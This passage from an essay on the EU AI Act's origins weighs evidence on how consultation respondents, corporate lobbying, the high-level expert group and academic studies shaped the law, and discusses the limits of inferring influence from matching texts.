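| NGOs and consumer organisations | 21.6% | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 21.8% | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Companies worried less than the other groups and wanted looser rules. Academics' views fell between those of companies and NGOs, but were closer to the NGOs'. The gap between business and everyone else was wider in countries with a strong commercial AI sector.

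The groups' answers differed only modestly. On strict rules, academics and companies were about a third of a point apart, and even companies averaged more than 4 out of 5. Five of the six requirements in the questionnaire became the five requirements for high-risk systems in the Commission's 2021 proposal, so almost every group could say the law matched its answers.

Tallberg and colleagues measured preferences, not influence, and they are cautious about applying their results to organisations that did not take part. They counted public authorities among the "others", so the scores do not show what national governments wanted. Later consultations drew fewer responses and dealt with specific legislative proposals, which makes them less useful for comparing general attitudes.

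### From position papers to the final text

Many respondents also attached position papers. In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *What Survives Legalisation?*, Lake (2026) compared 326 of the 440 papers with the White Paper and the final Act. Lake wrote rules to sort sentences by subject, such as innovation, fundamental rights or the design of regulation. About 9% of the sentences matched a rule.

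Lake then calculated how much weight each paper gave to each subject and sorted papers with similar priorities into six groups. The groups did not follow the usual division between industry and civil society. NGOs wrote 43.5% of the papers in the rights-oriented group, while academic institutions and business organisations wrote about 14.5% each. Academics were more prominent in the largest group, which focused on technical governance (standards, certification, transparency and risk assessment). Companies were also prominent in that group. Academics did not form their own group, so it is hard to identify a single academic position that the law either followed or ignored.

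Lake compared groups with official texts using cosine similarity, which is high when two documents cover subjects in similar proportions. Two documents that were each 60% about governance and 40% about rights would score 1, the maximum, regardless of their length. Between the White Paper and the Act, similarity to the official text fell least for the technical governance group, more for the rights-oriented group, and most for the groups that concentrated on innovation and on industry's compliance concerns.

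Lake calls the explanation "institutional filtering". A law has to state who must do what and who checks it, so claims already written in those terms are more likely to survive, whoever makes them. A professor's proposal that employers keep logs of a hiring tool's decisions is easier for a drafter to use than a statement that hiring should respect human dignity. This fits the history of the seven requirements, in which most of the robustness requirement became binding duties, while the Commission rejected societal and environmental well-being as too vague.

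This method has three problems as a test of influence. It mostly records what a sentence is about, so a paper in favour of strict human oversight and one in favour of very little can look alike. Any regulation will also contain more about procedures and supervision than a white paper, even if its drafters read no position papers. Lake argues that the pattern was already present in the Commission's 2021 proposal, but the comparison covers only the White Paper and the final Act, so it cannot show when the change happened. Lake accepts that similarity does not establish cause.

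Four years earlier, Loehr (2022) had also used a computer to analyse the consultation for a master's thesis at Lund University, *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics*. Loehr concluded that civil society groups, the smaller coalition, had more success than expected. The thesis appeared two years before lawmakers adopted the Act, so it cannot cover the final text. Loehr preferred text analysis to interviews because lobbyists and officials may give a biased account of their own success. That is a fair criticism, but comparing texts leaves out the people who could say where a phrase came from.

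Göksal and colleagues instead examined whether the Act is consistent with the EU's earlier ethics guidelines, policies and laws on AI, by coding and comparing the terms and subjects in each document. This can reveal contradictions, but consistency alone doesn't show that one document influenced another, since both may follow the same treaties or have been commissioned by the same institution.

### Meetings, money and governments

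Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a lobbying monitor, reported that 78% of high-level Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. Its earlier article, *Big Tech's last-minute blitz is further diluting the AI Act*, put the share at 86%. It also reported that corporate interests accounted for 66% of the meetings on the Act between members of Parliament and outside interests. The Commission figures may differ because the earlier article came out during negotiations. By either figure, academics, campaigners, trade unions and all other groups shared less than a quarter of the Commission meetings.

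These figures are good evidence of unequal access in the last year of negotiations. They are weaker evidence about the period before April 2021, when the expert group and the funded projects were trying to influence the Commission's draft. They also leave out the more junior officials who often write the text. A senior official could meet ten companies and still rely on one professor's report, although ten meetings give companies many more chances to dispute its findings.

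Five American technology companies spent more than €35 million on lobbying the EU in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies. The three funded projects received much less, about €9.7 million between them over more than four years, mostly for research. The lobbying budgets also covered many other laws, so the figures compare overall resources, not spending on the AI Act.

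Companies' influence is as hard to prove as researchers' influence. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) uses internal documents to describe how American technology companies lobbied through direct pressure, covert groups and experts they funded. It concludes that this lobbying reduced safety obligations and won exceptions for important products. One document shows that Meta sent 134 pages of proposed changes. The length shows Meta's effort, but proving influence would still require finding the changes in a later draft and ruling out other sources.

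Lake's results seem to contradict this account, because the industry-oriented papers' similarity to the official text fell the most. But both can be right, since Lake measured the balance of subjects across the whole law, while a company may care about one clause. A developer of general-purpose models that avoided a single expensive duty would count that as a success, even if the rest of the law went against it.

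In a 2023 open letter, about 150 companies warned that the Act "would jeopardise Europe’s competitiveness and technological sovereignty", as quoted in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. Three months later, more than 150 professors published their own open letter asking lawmakers to protect the fundamental rights impact assessment. Neither group got everything it wanted. Lawmakers kept binding rules for general-purpose models, and they kept the assessment but weakened it.

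The companies could also influence the law through national governments. French, German and Italian officials met technology companies in October 2023, and the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, then called for an "innovation-friendly" law. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha had access to the highest levels of government and used it to weaken the rules for model developers. Governments vote on the law in the Council, so a company that persuades a large member state gains an ally with formal power. The professors' main ally was Parliament, which also had a vote but had already adopted the assessment they wanted.

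The best evidence about these institutions comes from Palmiotto's *The AI Act Roller Coaster* (2025), which uses process tracing, a method that follows a decision through successive documents to find out who changed what, and when. Palmiotto found that Parliament pushed for stronger protection of fundamental rights in the final negotiations, while the Council had the decisive say on policing, migration and security. Process tracing comes closer to establishing cause than a comparison of the first and last texts because it also examines the steps between them. It identifies which institution changed a clause, but not necessarily who suggested the change.

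Academics' access varied a great deal even within the drafting of the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models. Academics appointed by the AI Office chaired the working groups that wrote the code and could edit it. Others took part as ordinary commenters and had less access than the model providers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, the ordinary participants, around 350 organisations including companies, campaign groups and academics, could not attend the workshops for those providers. American companies made up nearly half of those invited to the workshops.

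### Studies of the expert group

In a master's thesis at the University of Padua, *The role of experts in the decision-making process of the European Union*, Zara (2024) examined whether, how and when expert groups influence EU policy, with the AI group as the only case. Zara used official documents, the Commission's register of expert groups and earlier research to study the agenda-setting, formulation and evaluation stages of policy.

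This division is useful because a group can put a subject on the agenda without affecting the wording of the law, or supply wording after officials have already decided to act. But a single case cannot show how much influence is normal. Zara also chose the AI group because of the "crucial role" it had played, which assumes part of the answer. Comparing it with a group that officials had largely ignored would have made it easier to see what was special about the AI group.

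Zara notes that it is hard to interview officials about expert groups because meetings are secret, and uses information that earlier researchers collected from Commission officials. The thesis also draws on the political scientist Torbjörn Larsson, who described expert groups as places for "pre-cooking", where national representatives find shared solutions before formal talks begin. Most members of the AI group were not government representatives, but Smuha gives a similar explanation for why the Commission's departments accepted the ethics guidelines so quickly. If she is right, the group may have helped officials agree with each other as much as it gave them new information.

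The largest study of AI ethics documents is Gornet's (2025) doctoral thesis at Télécom Paris, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, which analysed 436 AI ethics charters. Some principles appeared mainly in the charters of particular kinds of organisation, while others had spread everywhere. Gornet also found that organisations used charters to communicate and to gain influence, so a company's charter may be partly an attempt to influence later government rules.

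Gornet concludes that the expert group "notably influenced" the AI Act, but adds that the Act also builds on the GDPR and product safety law. This is a reasonable reading of the documents, though the count of charters does not prove it and is more useful for showing which ideas were already common. If a principle appears in most charters, its presence in the Act is poor evidence that lawmakers took it from any one of them.

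Gornet also interviewed members of JTC 21, the committee that writes standards for the Act. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams, which their employers could afford. Academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and money and were often frustrated. The Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused many of the technical specialists, who were also under pressure to finish on time.

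Gornet expected the committee's AI trustworthiness framework to repeat existing ethical and legal requirements without making them much more precise. Committees avoid difficult choices about values by keeping the text general, so ideas from ethics charters are no more specific when they appear in the standards. Gornet prefers standards for particular uses. For instance, a standard for hiring tools could specify how to compare shortlisting rates for men and women, which a standard for all AI can hardly do.

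These interviews are much better evidence about access to standards work than a list of member organisations, because they show what participants can do once they have joined. They do not show how often an academic's proposal fails when a company's succeeds.

Officials' own accounts are rarer. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter at the Commission, has given interviews since lawmakers adopted it. In *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, published by the investment firm Brighteye Ventures, he complains that Parliament and the Council kept adding obligations to the text instead of refining it. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports from another interview that ChatGPT appeared when the Council was a week from finishing its draft, which created "enormous time pressure".

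Mazzini has reason to defend his draft and to blame the institutions that changed it, but his account of the timing is credible because the Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release. For the earlier period, the most valuable question for a drafter would be which requirements officials had planned before they read the expert group's guidelines.

### Why matching words do not prove cause

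A match between a clause in the law and researchers' advice is good evidence of influence only if the clause would have been unlikely without that advice.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that drafters relied on a project's report recommending human oversight. If they did, there is a 90% chance that the law requires human oversight. If they did not, the chance is still 75%, because many others asked for the same thing. Finding the requirement in the law then raises the chance that they relied on the report from 20% to only about 23%.

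The report might also recommend something unusual, such as compulsory ethics officers. The chance that the law includes them might be 30% if drafters used the report and 1% if they did not. Finding ethics officers in the law would then raise the chance that drafters used the report from 20% to 88%. SHERPA recommended them, but lawmakers left them out. With the same numbers, their absence lowers the chance that drafters used the report only from 20% to 15%, because drafters can read a report carefully and still reject its most original idea.

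The expert group, the funded projects and the Commission may share ideas because they all worked from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and data protection law. People who start from the same legal texts often write similar lists, even if they haven't read each other's.

Officials may also choose advisers who already agree with them, so some of the agreement between the guidelines and the 2021 proposal may come from views that officials and advisers shared before the expert group first met. Testing this would require policy notes written before the Commission chose the members.

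The third difficulty is that many ideas, such as better ways to complain, had more than one supporter. Suppose ten organisations ask for a clause and lawmakers would have added it if any three had asked. Removing one organisation changes nothing, so none of them passes the fourth-level test that the law would have been different without it, even though the ten together caused the change. The fourth level of influence is therefore a fair test of a project that claims a clause as its own achievement, but it can understate what researchers achieve as a group.

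### The case for real influence

The best argument that the expert group changed the law is based on what the Act's duties cover. Product safety law explains the Act's procedures, but not why its duties cover training data and human oversight. Drafters needed to describe a safe and fair AI system, and the Commission acknowledged using a list already written by the expert group, which it had set up itself.

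The order of events and Recital 27 support this account. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, compared the guidelines with the Act and the code of practice. They are very critical of the EU's approach, but they too found continuity across all three.

Oleart and Flores Moleón's finding and Gornet's are weaker evidence together than two independent findings would be, because both rely partly on the same official documents. For example, Oleart and Flores Moleón quote Recital 27 as evidence of the connection. The human oversight requirement may also come from data protection law, which already gave people some protection against fully automated decisions.

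The expert group may have supplied the idea of banning social scoring, since its recommendation came before the other sources the Commission cited. But the Commission left the recommendation out of the White Paper, even though officials could already read it. The advice did not change between the White Paper and the proposal of April 2021, so something else must have persuaded the Commission to act on it. Possible causes include the consultation, campaigners, Parliament and a change of mind among officials.

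### Expertise as legitimation

The competing explanation is that officials used experts to lend credibility to choices they had already made. Ide-Kostic (2024), in *Developing the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, starts the law's history with von der Leyen's 100-day promise. On this view, the decision to regulate was political, and the experts gave it a respectable history and a vocabulary few people could object to.

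Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, explain that vocabulary using the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an "empty signifier", a word whose meaning stays open so that people with conflicting aims can unite behind it. Their example is "sustainability". Supporters of green growth take it to mean investing in energy-saving technology, while supporters of degrowth take it to mean using less energy, and both can campaign for it.

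They read "trustworthy AI" the same way, and associate the three parts of the expert group's definition (lawful, ethical and robust) with legal experts, ethicists and the AI industry. The term lets all three groups support one project without settling their differences. Metzinger had dismissed it as nonsense, but they think its openness serves a political purpose. That openness also helps explain why the Commission kept the word after SHERPA advised against it, since a more exact term might have lost some supporters.

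Stamboliev and Christiaens conclude from a close reading of the guidelines that industry's demands dominate the ethical ones, leaving ethicists with an uncomfortable choice between approving industry projects and openly opposing them. Their conclusion is an interpretation of texts and does not test what happened in the group's meetings. They treat ethics and industry as separate camps but admit that the two overlap in practice. Smuha and Hasselbalch, who saw the discussions, reported that the disagreements often did not follow this division.

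Oleart and Flores Moleón extend the argument to the law. They coded the guidelines, the Act and the code of practice under eight headings, including the future each document presents as desirable, the risks it covers and who is responsible for managing them. The expert group asked for public participation and attention to the environment, and warned that ethics is not a matter of ticking boxes. In the code, by contrast, trust depends mainly on reports, tests and audits. Oleart and Flores Moleón call the term "human-centric" "political bullshit", arguing that it hides conflicts between AI companies and the rest of society.

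Their account of what disappeared is convincing on participation but overstated on the environment. They write that the Act does not acknowledge the direct material effects of developing AI, but the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption. Lake's institutional filtering is also a simpler explanation for much of the shift towards paperwork.

Gamerdinger and Willers (2025), in *Solving AI ethics?*, found that professionals, like officials, can use ethics for their own purposes. They studied how a group of experts in the insurance sector turned the general principles of the European Group on Ethics and the expert group into practical guidelines. Using interviews, internal documents and other published material, they found that this process gave power to professionals who could claim both technical and ethical expertise, and that these professionals "solved"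 AI ethics in a way that strengthened their own position in the industry.

They call this "instrumentalization from below". A profession already close to a company's data can present itself as the natural guardian of fair AI, and may sincerely believe it. In the usual picture of legitimation, by contrast, politicians or companies at the top use ethicists as decoration. The study covers guidelines in one sector rather than the AI Act, so it does not show that the Act's advisers behaved similarly. But it gives a reason to look at who gains work and status from each recommendation. The expert group's proposal for 720 professorial chairs in AI ethics is an obvious example.

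The best evidence in the Act's history that the Commission used the group's advice to legitimise its choices is that it followed the advice selectively. It adopted the requirements on data, documentation, oversight and robustness, which fitted product law, and left out or weakened those that did not. It cited the group's advice on social scoring only after it had decided on a ban, and perhaps only to satisfy the Regulatory Scrutiny Board.

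This explanation can be hard to test because it seems to fit every outcome. If the Commission adopts the experts' advice, they were chosen because they agreed, and if it rejects the advice, they never mattered. A fair test would look for advice that officials accepted even though it was unwelcome or against their interests. The funded projects' guidance on ethics by design doesn't qualify, since research officials had asked for it and it remained voluntary. Binding human oversight is a better candidate because it imposed costs on companies that the Commission also wanted to help, but it is inconclusive because officials may have wanted it anyway.

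Legitimation can also give experts influence that officials did not plan. After the Commission publicly endorsed the seven requirements in April 2019, proposing a law with no trace of them would have been awkward. Members of Parliament could then hold the Commission to its own guidelines, and in 2023 they voted to apply six of the seven requirements to all AI. The negotiators reduced this to a recital, but the attempt was possible only because an earlier Commission had officially approved the group's list, whatever its reasons.
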